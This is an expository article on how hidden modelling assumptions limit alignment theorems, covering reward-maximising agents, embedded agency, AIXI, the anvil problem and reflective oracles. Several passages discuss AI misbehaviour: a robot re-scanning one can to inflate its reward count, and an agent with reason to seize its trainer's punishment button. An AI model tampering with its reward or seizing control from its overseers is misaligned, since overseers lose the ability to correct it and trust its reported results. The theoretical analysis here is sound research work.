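# Hidden modelling assumptions in alignment theorems: when a proof holds in the model but not in the world

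## What an alignment theorem says and where its assumptions sit

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers and users intend. Much of the work on it is experimental, but some is mathematical. A researcher writes a simplified description of an AI system and its surroundings, called a model, and proves that the system behaves well or badly in that model. Such a result is an alignment theorem. For example, the well-known off-switch game contains a proof that a robot will let a human switch it off.

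Every theorem has the form "if the assumptions of the model hold, then the conclusion follows." For example, a model of a lock might represent the key as a list of five heights and the lock as five pins, and a proof might establish that the cylinder turns only for the one list that fits. A burglar can still take the door off its hinges. This doesn't refute the proof, because the model doesn't include the hinges. When an assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect it.

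Computer scientists had this argument about ordinary programs a generation earlier. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, which the designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that proving the warning software correct would not have helped. A correctness proof relates a program to a model of its task, but does not establish that the model fits the world. Smith's main complaint was that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. He also gave the example of a traffic light that detects cars by their metal and leaves a cyclist waiting because a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the sensor.

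The gap between model and world is wider for AI than for most software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that engineers define the correctness of an ordinary program against a fixed and known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes basing AI safety on quantitative guarantees, accordingly describes a proof of safety as relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

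### The standard model, with a can-collecting robot

Most alignment theorems use a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The decision-maker is the agent and everything else is the environment. At each time step the agent observes a state, here a high or low battery charge, and picks an action. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the charge is low, go and recharge. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward, which is one point for each can and minus three if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot.

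A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action given what it has seen. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the whole set-up is a Markov decision process. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of its total reward, meaning the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The total usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step:

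G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any starting state, and every finite Markov decision process has at least one.

Sutton and Barto leave the robot's parameters as letters, so the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a successful search yields 2 cans on average, a wait yields 1, and γ is 0.9. Searching on a high charge leaves the charge low half the time, and searching on a low charge kills the battery half the time. Starting from a high charge, a robot that always searches has an expected return of only 8.75, because it is penalised each time it needs rescuing. A robot that always waits gets 10. The optimal policy, which is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low, gets about 13.8. Regret is the difference between the expected return of the best policy for the agent's environment and the agent's own expected return,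 so the waiting robot's regret is about 3.8.

Utility is a broader notion than reward, and measures how good an outcome is to someone. The office manager has a utility function over clean floors, undisturbed staff and electricity bills. The robot receives a stream of reward numbers, which may or may not track the manager's utility.

So far the robot's designers know all the probabilities. Suppose instead that the robot may have a new battery, which survives a low-charge search nine times in ten, or an old one, which survives five times in ten. The robot's prior, its belief before any evidence, is say one half for each. It searches on low charge and the battery dies. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the battery dying under that hypothesis (0.1 for new, 0.5 for old), then rescales the results to sum to one. The posterior, the belief after the evidence, is therefore one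 sixth for new and five sixths for old.

This works if one of the two hypotheses is true. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. If the battery actually dies whenever the office is cold, neither of the robot's hypotheses is true, and no evidence will lead it to the right one. Its model is then misspecified, and its uncertainty does not cover the truth. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes which guarantees remain in this case. A Bayesian predictor still does almost as well as its best hypothesis, with an extra loss of at most log(1/π), where π is the prior weight of that hypothesis (one bit if π is one half). But the posterior can swing back and forth forever, stated probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages or of what causes what can be arbitrarily wrong. A guarantee about prediction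 also does not ensure that the agent acts well.

### Premise, form and reading

A modelling assumption is anything the mathematics takes for granted about the situation. Stated premises, such as "suppose the human is rational", are the easiest to spot. A reader can question such a premise, remove it and check whether the proof still holds. Sutton and Barto state their assumptions explicitly. Calculating an optimal policy exactly requires known probabilities, enough computing power, and states that carry all the relevant history, which they call "rarely true in practice". Backgammon satisfies the assumptions about probabilities and states, but it has about 10²⁰ positions, so the calculation would take thousands of years.

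Other assumptions are implicit in the mathematical notation. Writing A(low) = {search, wait, recharge}, for example, assumes that the robot can do only three things. Writing down a reward also carries assumptions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on work by Bowling and colleagues to explain when a reward number can capture a goal. The preferences behind the goal must satisfy five axioms, the four classical ones of expected-utility theory and one about time. A designer who writes down a reward accepts all five, probably without having thought about any of them. The completeness axiom, for example, requires that every pair of outcomes be comparable, so no reward function can represent a person who finds two goods, such as happiness and justice, incomparable. Another axiom excludes some ordinary attitudes to risk.

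The third place is outside the mathematics, in how we match symbols to things, such as a variable to the off switch or a number to the count of cans. In the lock proof, it is the step from "the cylinder turns" to "the door opens". The logician J. Barkley Rosser asked about a precise definition meant to match a vague intuition, "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) placed his question at the head of their critique of program verification. Today, theorems are often about an agent that maximises its objective, and readers apply them to a neural network trained on that objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this step the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and argues that it fails because approximation, estimation and optimisation errors all keep a trained model from fully satisfying its objective.

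Assumptions of form are easy to miss because they can't be denied in the model's own terms. No premise forbids the can-collecting robot from tipping over a wastebasket to make more work for itself, but the model includes no such action. Papers throughout a literature also share the same form, so comparing two of them will not expose it. Reinforcement learning, for example, starts from the environment, although Abel and his co-authors remark that researchers in the field rarely argue against the importance of modelling agents.

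Assumptions of reading, which concern what the proof's terms stand for in the world, are even harder to catch because no step of the proof depends on them. Readers accept them because the terms have suggestive names. If "human" were renamed "x₇" throughout, every line would remain valid, and a proof checker would accept both versions.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes two ways to narrow the gap between a model and reality. The theorist can make the model more realistic, or the engineer can change the real system to fit the model more closely. In the lock example, the theorist would include the door's hinges in the model, while the engineer would weld them. Either repair relies on further assumptions, such as the strength of the wall.

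### Four assumptions that recur

Four modelling assumptions carry a large share of the published alignment theorems.

- **Cartesian boundary:** the agent's reasoning lies outside the environment and touches it only through fixed input and output channels.
- **Incorruptible reward:** the signal the agent receives is the reward its designers meant it to have.
- **Rational overseer:** the human who evaluates, corrects or switches off the agent always picks the option that is best by her own utility function.
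- **Fixed action space:** the agent can do what is on the list of actions and nothing else.

The overseer's rationality is usually a stated premise, but it also depends on the assumption of form that she has a single utility function. The other three assumptions are mostly ones of form.

The action list gives the can-collecting robot two options when its charge is high and three when it is low, so there are six policies that always do the same thing in the same state. A policy is "optimal" if none of these six, nor any random mixture of them, does better. A physical robot with an arm and a gripper could also lift full cans off people's desks, and the theorem is no evidence either way about whether it would.

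Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's casing, because the reward defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is a sensible convention for setting up problems, but it is a substantive claim when applied to a real machine. A real can counter is a sensor and some memory, and a robot with a gripper might pass the same can in front of the sensor repeatedly. The standard model has only one reward and no separate symbol for what the designers wanted, so it cannot represent this as a failure, and the robot that inflates its count is by definition doing well.

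### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The rest of the standard model depends on the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment, and theorists choose where to draw it. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, and include in the agent only what it controls absolutely. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) showed that the optimal values depend on whether a pre-processing step counts as part of the agent or the environment, and that the same analysis can then give different performance bounds for a single problem.

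Demski and Garrabrant ask what happens if there is no line to draw. They describe two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself. He is a dualistic agent. His exact mathematical counterpart is AIXI, an idealised agent whose policy, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it, nothing in the environment can overwrite. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is an embedded agent, and she lacks all of Alexei's advantages:

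- She has no well-defined input and output channels. If the world contains a copy of her, or a good prediction of her, her decision has effects that do not pass through her own hands.
- She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. Realizability goes.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, and has to worry whether the improved version will keep her goals.
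- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything else, so trouble can start inside her, for instance in a subroutine that begins to pursue an end of its own.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the four overlap, and show that losing the boundary causes trouble even in a very small problem. An agent that wants money must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The standard method is to compute the expected value of each action and choose the action with the higher value. But suppose the agent can examine its own program and work out that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is then zero, so the expected value conditional on taking the five is 0/0.

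The problem gets worse when the agent uses logic instead of probability. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice would yield, takes the five dollars if it finds a proof that the five is worth more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it could prove the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it would take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove, by reasoning about its own program, that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the five dollars.

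Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that real machines will lose money this way, and they note that people make the choice without difficulty. *Embedded Agency* is an informal survey and does not estimate how far a practical system departs from the dualistic ideal. It argues that the right answer is obvious from outside because whoever posed the problem had already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it. Demski and Garrabrant call this division "most of the work". A theorist who writes "choose the action a that maximises f(a)" has made the same division before proving anything.

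## AIXI and the anvil: an agent whose model leaves out its own body

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. Hutter (2003) proposed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a general and precise statement of the AI problem. He observed that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because the problem of driving is hard even to define. Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, stands in for AIXI.

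### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The machines share two tapes. In each cycle the agent writes an action on one, and the environment reads it and writes a percept, made up of an observation and a reward, on the other. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach, so the model has a Cartesian boundary between agent and environment built into it.

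AIXI considers every program that could be generating its environment. Each hypothesis is a program that takes in actions and produces percepts, possibly with some randomness. AIXI has infinitely many hypotheses about its whole environment, compared with the can-collecting robot's two about its battery. Hutter's only assumption about the world is that one of these programs generates it, which is a realizability assumption over the broadest class of hypotheses he could manage.

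The prior favours simple programs. If K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment ν, then ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)). A 10-bit environment starts with a weight of 1/1024, and every extra bit halves it. AIXI predicts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses, which Hutter writes as ξ:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions), summed over all environments ν

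As percepts come in, Bayes' rule shifts the weight towards the programs that predicted them. AIXI then chooses its next action, a₁, by looking ahead to a final cycle m:

a₁ = arg max(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

The bracket after each "max" or "Σ" contains the variable it ranges over, e stands for a percept and r for the reward in it, and ξ is conditioned on everything seen so far. For each action available now, the agent considers every percept that might follow. After each of those percepts, it assumes it will take the best next action, considers every percept that might follow that action, and continues in this way to the last cycle. It adds up the rewards along each path, weights the total by the probability of the path, and picks the present action with the highest average.

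A small example with made-up numbers shows why the maximising and averaging have to alternate. Suppose only two programs remain. In the 3-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the 5-bit program, the rewards are swapped. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling, and the agent has two presses remaining. If it starts with the left button, it gets 1 with probability 0.8, presses left again, and ends with 2. With probability 0.2 it gets 0, switches to the right button, and ends with 1. The average is 1.8, against 1.2 for starting with the right button, so AIXI presses left. A planner that had to fix both presses in advance could average at most 1.6. The difference comes from max(a₂), which selects the best second press given the result of the first.

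AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it, even in principle. Hutter also defined a cut-down version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that take at most time t per cycle. AIXItl is computable, but its own computing time grows as t × 2^l, which makes it far too slow to be practical.

### What mathematicians have proved about AIXI

The classic optimality result for AIXI is that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves this in a few lines. AIXI maximises a weighted average of its performance over all environments, and every weight is positive. A policy that was never worse than AIXI and was better in at least one environment would therefore have a higher average, which contradicts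 the definition of AIXI.

Another result shows that while AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of the reward this policy will bring converges to the true value with probability one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, stress that this result holds only "on policy". AIXI learns to predict the consequences of what it does, but generally not of what it never tries.

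Leike and Hutter also proved that the Pareto result is trivial, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If some other policy dominated one that always does nothing, the two would have to act differently at some point after identical histories. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing at that point and 0 forever if it does anything else. This environment is computable, so it belongs to the class, and the other policy does worse in it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the constructed environment has only finitely many states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes.

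AIXI's prior also depends on the programming language used to measure program length, or in Hutter's setting on the choice of universal Turing machine. This hardly matters for pure prediction, since a change of language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter found no such bound for an agent that acts. They built a "dogmatic" prior that gives a large weight to an environment which behaves normally as long as the agent follows some prescribed policy, and gives no reward ever again once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and so never discovers that deviating would not have ended its rewards. In their example, AIXI predicts a sequence of bits and gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. They conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent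 on the choice of language.

### The anvil

A real machine running something like AIXI would have a physical processor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, argued that such a machine would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens, because it cannot conceive that an outside event could change how it computes.

The cause is in the formula, which assumes that the agent can still choose its actions after the anvil falls. Let a₁ be "drop the anvil", and let e₁ be the percept that follows, say a black camera image and no reward. The next term is max(a₂), as it would be after any other percept, and max(a₃) comes later. As in the button example, max(a₂) represents an agent that sees the result of its first action and then chooses well. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and compute percepts, so none of them gives a probability for what the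 agent will do next. They can describe a world in which the robot's arms stop moving and the rewards stop for good, but not one in which a broken processor produces the next action.

AIXI can represent damage to its body, and even to the wiring between its decisions and its limbs, but not damage to the process that makes its decisions. Rob Bensinger, who developed Yudkowsky's argument at length, published comments from unnamed AIXI specialists. One of them observed that if damage to a chip turns every "left" into "right", AIXI can treat this as one more computable environment, in which the order "left" moves the right arm. But if a loose memory board would make the machine forget the last hour and plan badly from then on, AIXI's forecast would still contain an agent that remembers everything and picks the best action.

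Building AIXI would also violate its realizability assumption. Every hypothesis is a computable program, but AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis describes a world that contains AIXI. AIXItl has a similar problem because it is too long to be one of the programs it considers. Embedded variants of AIXI start by changing the class of hypotheses.

Nobody has proved that AIXI would drop the anvil. AIXI explores only when exploring raises expected reward. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5 per step if it leaves the anvil alone, and assigns probability 0.9 to getting 0 forever after dropping it and 0.1 to getting 1 forever. Dropping the anvil then has an expected reward of 0.1 per step, so AIXI leaves it alone. With some other probabilities, it would drop the anvil. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic construction implies that AIXI's first act would be to drop the anvil under one choice of programming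 language and to walk away under another. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore stronger than AIXI's definition supports. The definition only leaves open the possibility that AIXI would drop the anvil.

### Would experience teach caution?

Marcus Hutter doubts that the anvil would matter in practice. Cole Wyeth, who has worked with him on AIXI, reports that Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would leave the anvil alone. People believed for centuries that their minds were immaterial souls, and they mostly got along fine. Another account of Hutter's view, from the discussion of Bensinger's argument, is that AIXI would watch its own hand through its camera and so model nearly all its hardware, except possibly the part that produces the actions.

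Bensinger examined a reply of this kind in a dialogue. Its defender of AIXI proposes to train the agent as parents train a child, with a small punishment whenever it comes near a cliff. Bensinger answers that AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, and would notice that punishments arrive when the trainer's hand is near the button. It would then predict that the cliff is harmless when the trainer is away. Small punishments at the edge are also weak evidence about the bottom, where there might be a large reward. (An agent trained in this way also has a reason to seize the button, which is a separate problem.)

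These answers show that training could fail, not that it must. Several of Bensinger's readers pointed out that small children have the same gaps in their knowledge and survive because their parents watch them. But this reply assumes that somebody supplies the right experiences before the agent has dangerous powers, and that the prior generalises from them in the right direction. The theorem about on-policy prediction doesn't help here, because a careful agent has not dropped the anvil.

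Wyeth and Hutter traced their disagreement to the question of what AIXI does after an action it did not choose. If engineers use electrodes to force the machine to make a bad move, AIXI as usually defined accepts the move as part of its record of actions and learns nothing about its own vulnerability. Wyeth prefers a version that ignores this record and works out from its percepts what it would have chosen. When the visible result does not match that choice, this version treats the tampering as a fact about the environment. After enough harmless tampering, it would see a falling anvil as tampering that never ends. Wyeth thinks this version would avoid the anvil, given some guidance from its engineers. His argument requires the machine to reconstruct its past choices correctly, and he grants that the argument is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI.

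### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Some critics of Bensinger reply that the problem has nothing to do with self-knowledge. They argue that any agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes err, however well it understands its own body, and if an error is irreversible, the agent learns too late.

A simple proof supports the objection. An agent must walk through one of two doors at the first step. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent cannot know which is which. (Leike and Hutter use an environment of this type, with "heaven" and "hell" behind the two choices.) Let p be the probability that the agent's policy takes the left door.

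- If the left door is the good one, the agent expects p per step where the best policy gets 1, so its regret is 1 − p per step.
- If the right door is the good one, the agent expects 1 − p, so its regret is p per step.

The larger of p and 1 − p is at least 1/2, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 1/2 a step. Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1/2, and a policy that always takes the same door has a worst case of 1. More computing power or a more accurate self-model wouldn't help, because the only informative percept arrives after the choice. With the two buttons, by contrast, an agent that can switch loses at most one unit of reward in total, so its regret per step shrinks towards zero with more presses.

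Theorists who want a learning guarantee therefore usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter mention the example of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to a state it has left. In these environments, a far-sighted Bayesian agent eventually performs as well as the best policy.

Without recoverability, forcing the agent to explore may make things worse. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that explores enough for its average performance to approach the best still available, whatever the programming language. To do so, it must take actions it has judged very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet this standard by walking into a trap, because the best reward available inside a trap is low and easy to get, so an agent destroyed by an anvil might still count as performing optimally.

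So the critics are right that a model of the agent's own body could not remove the worst case. Only knowledge from elsewhere, such as a label on the door, can do that. But they have not shown that the missing self-model is harmless, since it affects which labels the agent can interpret. A person who sees an anvil crush somebody else concludes that it would crush her too, because she counts herself as the same kind of thing. Bensinger objects that AIXI cannot make this inference. It can learn that machines under anvils stop moving, but it has no hypothesis in which it is one of those machines, so it has to infer its own future percepts from their fate less directly.

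### Death as missing probability

Under the standard definition, AIXI can represent the end of its experience, contrary to another of Bensinger's claims. Some programs in AIXI's class run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can exclude them all, because that would require solving the halting problem (deciding in general whether a program will ever finish). In such an environment, the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than one.

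Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the shortfall is the probability of death. If the possible percepts have a total probability of 0.9, the agent dies at this step with probability 0.1, meaning that it receives no percept and never acts again. They proved that a reward-maximising agent treats this exactly like entering a state it cannot leave, where every reward is 0. The zero follows from the formula, which adds up rewards only over the percepts that arrive.

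Because death is worth 0, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent chooses to die. Suppose an agent has ten steps left at a reward of 0.5 each, and could instead pull a lever that kills it immediately. Survival is worth 5, so the agent leaves the lever alone. If we subtract 1 from every reward, survival is worth −5, death is still worth 0, and the agent pulls the lever. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the subtraction would not affect such a choice, because both options run for the same number of steps and lose the same amount. Here it lowers only the value of survival, because an agent that dies immediately avoids the ten reduced rewards.

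Martin and colleagues proved two results about an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent avoids certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Hutter's 2003 paper assumes nonnegative rewards, partly because AIXItl needs them, so on this reading an assumption made partly for technical convenience also determines whether the agent avoids death.

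Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could exploit the effect. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, possibly before it became dangerous to anyone else. They concede that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

They also proved that AIXI's estimate of the danger on its actual path goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true danger is, which counts against the hope that experience teaches caution. Suppose the real environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent also considers a safe environment that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of "risky" against "safe" by 0.9. After twenty steps, an agent that started with even odds gives the risky hypothesis a probability of only about 11 percent, although the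 danger has not changed. Only the agent's death would favour the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from that. An AIXI that has never gone near a cliff may still believe that the cliff is deadly. A near miss could also teach it something if it lowered the agent's rewards, but otherwise surviving one makes the agent bolder.

All of this depends on reading the missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question that reading. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of dying. A hypothesis may simply have run out of predictions. They propose to treat the shortfall as total ignorance about what comes next, and to value each policy by the worst continuation that this ignorance allows. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and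 the two readings agree. Otherwise they can come apart. Take the lever again, with rewards that range from 0 to 1 before the subtraction and from −1 to 0 after it:

| | Original rewards | After subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive ten steps | 5 | −5 |
| Pull the lever, shortfall read as death | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the lever, shortfall read as ignorance | 0 | −10 |

Under the ignorance reading the agent leaves the lever alone in both cases, but another example from Wyeth and Hutter shows that this reading can also make an agent reckless. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the percepts each time. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end of the percepts is read as death. If it is read as ignorance, the worst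 continuation gives 1 a step, the lowest reward in the example, and the risky policy is worth 4/3, so the agent takes a gamble it would refuse under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter add that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some principled way of filling it in would be better.

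## AIXI placed inside its environment: what has been proved and what has not

None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI, and researchers have proposed several repairs.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

A function is computable if some program prints its value and stops. It is limit-computable if some program prints an endless series of guesses that converges to the value, without ever indicating how close the latest guess is. The probabilities that AIXI's hypotheses assign are easier to compute than limit-computable functions in general, because a program can approximate them from below, with guesses that only ever rise. Choosing AIXI's actions is harder, because it requires averaging over all the hypotheses and then finding the best action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that AIXI may not even be limit-computable,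 unless it is allowed to choose actions slightly worse than the best.

A world containing a working AIXI would have to produce AIXI's actions, so it would be at least as hard to compute as AIXI. Realizability therefore fails in any world where AIXI has been built.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's list. If we add it, agent 2's beliefs change, so its own best policy changes too, and the new one may be missing from agent 1's list. If we add that one, agent 1's best policy changes, and it may again be missing from agent 2's list. The agents need a list that already contains the best replies to itself. Game theorists call the problem of finding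 such a list the grain of truth problem, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993.

Matching pennies shows why the problem is hard. Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose both follow fixed rules and each has learned to predict the other perfectly. Anna then shows whatever Ben is about to show, and Ben shows the opposite of what Anna is about to show, which is impossible. So either at least one player is predicting wrongly or not acting on the predictions, or the players are randomising. For two decades after Kalai and Lehrer, most general results on the problem were impossibility proofs.

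### Joint AIXI

Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter studied the most direct way to put AIXI into its own model. Other researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but nobody had proved that it would. AIXI's hypotheses generate only percepts, whereas each hypothesis of "joint AIXI" is a program that generates the whole history, alternating actions and percepts, as a single sequence. Like AIXI, joint AIXI favours simple programs. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and calculates the probability of each possible next percept.

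Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world. In an invented example, two hypotheses have equal weight. In one, a lever pays a reward of 1 and the agent pulls it with probability 0.9. In the other, the lever pays nothing and the agent pulls it with probability 0.1. When joint AIXI considers pulling the lever, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the weight of the paying hypothesis to 0.9, so it expects a reward of 0.9. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.5, because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to actions and so an action doesn't change their weights. Philosophers call joint AIXI's way of choosing evidential decision theory.

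Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a simple environment. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the next percept is a copy of that bit, which is also the reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's model assigns to the whole run of correct percepts goes to 0.

The agent's probability for the correct next percept falls short of 1 by some fixed margin infinitely often, though the agent need not come to expect the wrong percept. If that probability were 0.9 on fifty occasions, the probability of the whole run would be at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, and it would keep shrinking. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because the copying rule is one of its hypotheses and predicts every percept with certainty. AIXI's probability for the whole run therefore never falls below that hypothesis's initial weight.

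Joint AIXI has no separate hypothesis for the copying rule. Each of its programs combines a rule for percepts with a rule for actions, and a program loses weight whenever it fails to predict an action, even if it predicted every percept correctly. Someone who controls the actions can exploit this.

Normalising the agent's probabilities fixes much of the problem. As with ordinary AIXI, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, and normalising rescales them so that they add up to 1. For example, if the agent gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.1 to the only other, the rescaled values are 6/7 and 1/7. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the environment is deterministic, belongs to AIXI's class and never stops, the normalised agent's probability for the correct next percept goes to 1, whoever chooses the actions.

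The copying environment is deterministic, so the normalised agent learns it. Rescaling does not change the ratio between the two percepts' probabilities, so the original agent's probability for the wrong percept must also become negligible relative to its probability for the right one. The probability missing from the correct percept is therefore the probability of no percept at all. If we read this shortfall as the probability of death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, joint AIXI can learn that the world copies its last action and still, again and again, assign a substantial probability to dying at the next step.

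The positive theorem does not establish how fast the agent learns, whereas ordinary AIXI learns fast along its actual path. The theorem also excludes environments with any randomness. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to such environments, but the question is open.

The theorem about failure assumes that an adversary chooses the agent's actions, which is an odd assumption for a result about embedded agents. A deployed joint AIXI would choose its own. The adversary's sequence of actions can cause the failure only if it is uncomputable. In the copying environment, the best policy is to send 1 forever, which is a computable sequence, so an agent that settled on it would learn the rule. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would settle on it. Joint AIXI is itself uncomputable, so we cannot rule out the damaging sequence just because it is uncomputable. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that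 they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

They also mention in passing a compromise in which the agent keeps the joint programs but scores each one only on its percepts. The resulting predictor gives the correct percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI would, so it passes the copying test against any adversary.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

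Joint AIXI runs into difficulty because its history does not come from any of its hypotheses. Reflective oracles, introduced by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano in 2015, remove this difficulty by making the hypotheses as powerful as the agent. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. A machine can ask a reflective oracle whether a given machine, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The machine in question may also use the oracle, and may even be the one asking. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

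The oracle must be allowed to randomise, because a machine can query it about whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may randomise. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all machines at once.

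Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solved the grain of truth problem by giving agents and their hypotheses access to the same reflective oracle. An agent then needs only the oracle to compute its best policy, so the agent is itself a machine of the kind its hypotheses describe. The resulting class contains every computable strategy, and also the best strategies for agents with any reasonable prior over the class, so realizability holds again even when the world contains many similar agents.

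In matching pennies, Bayesian players who care mostly about the present round provably end up choosing heads or tails with close to equal probability, although they are not designed to randomise. If the players don't know the game, they have to explore more than a Bayesian agent may be willing to. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that such a player is within a given margin of its best reply goes to 1, even if the players start out unaware that there are other players. But a player can meet this standard even after it has walked into a trap, as BayesExp can.

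Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are these players. A real computer could therefore, in principle, run an approximation that improves the longer it runs. No one has shown anything as good for ordinary AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

All the players must use the same reflective oracle, but there are many such oracles, and they can disagree, for example about what probabilities to give a machine that never produces an output. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify this assumption in general, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for one agent that predicts itself and its surroundings, and those surroundings need not use the oracle at all.

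The theory also still assumes unlimited computing power, so its agent has no use for a faster processor. Wyeth and Hutter regard this assumption as the serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself.

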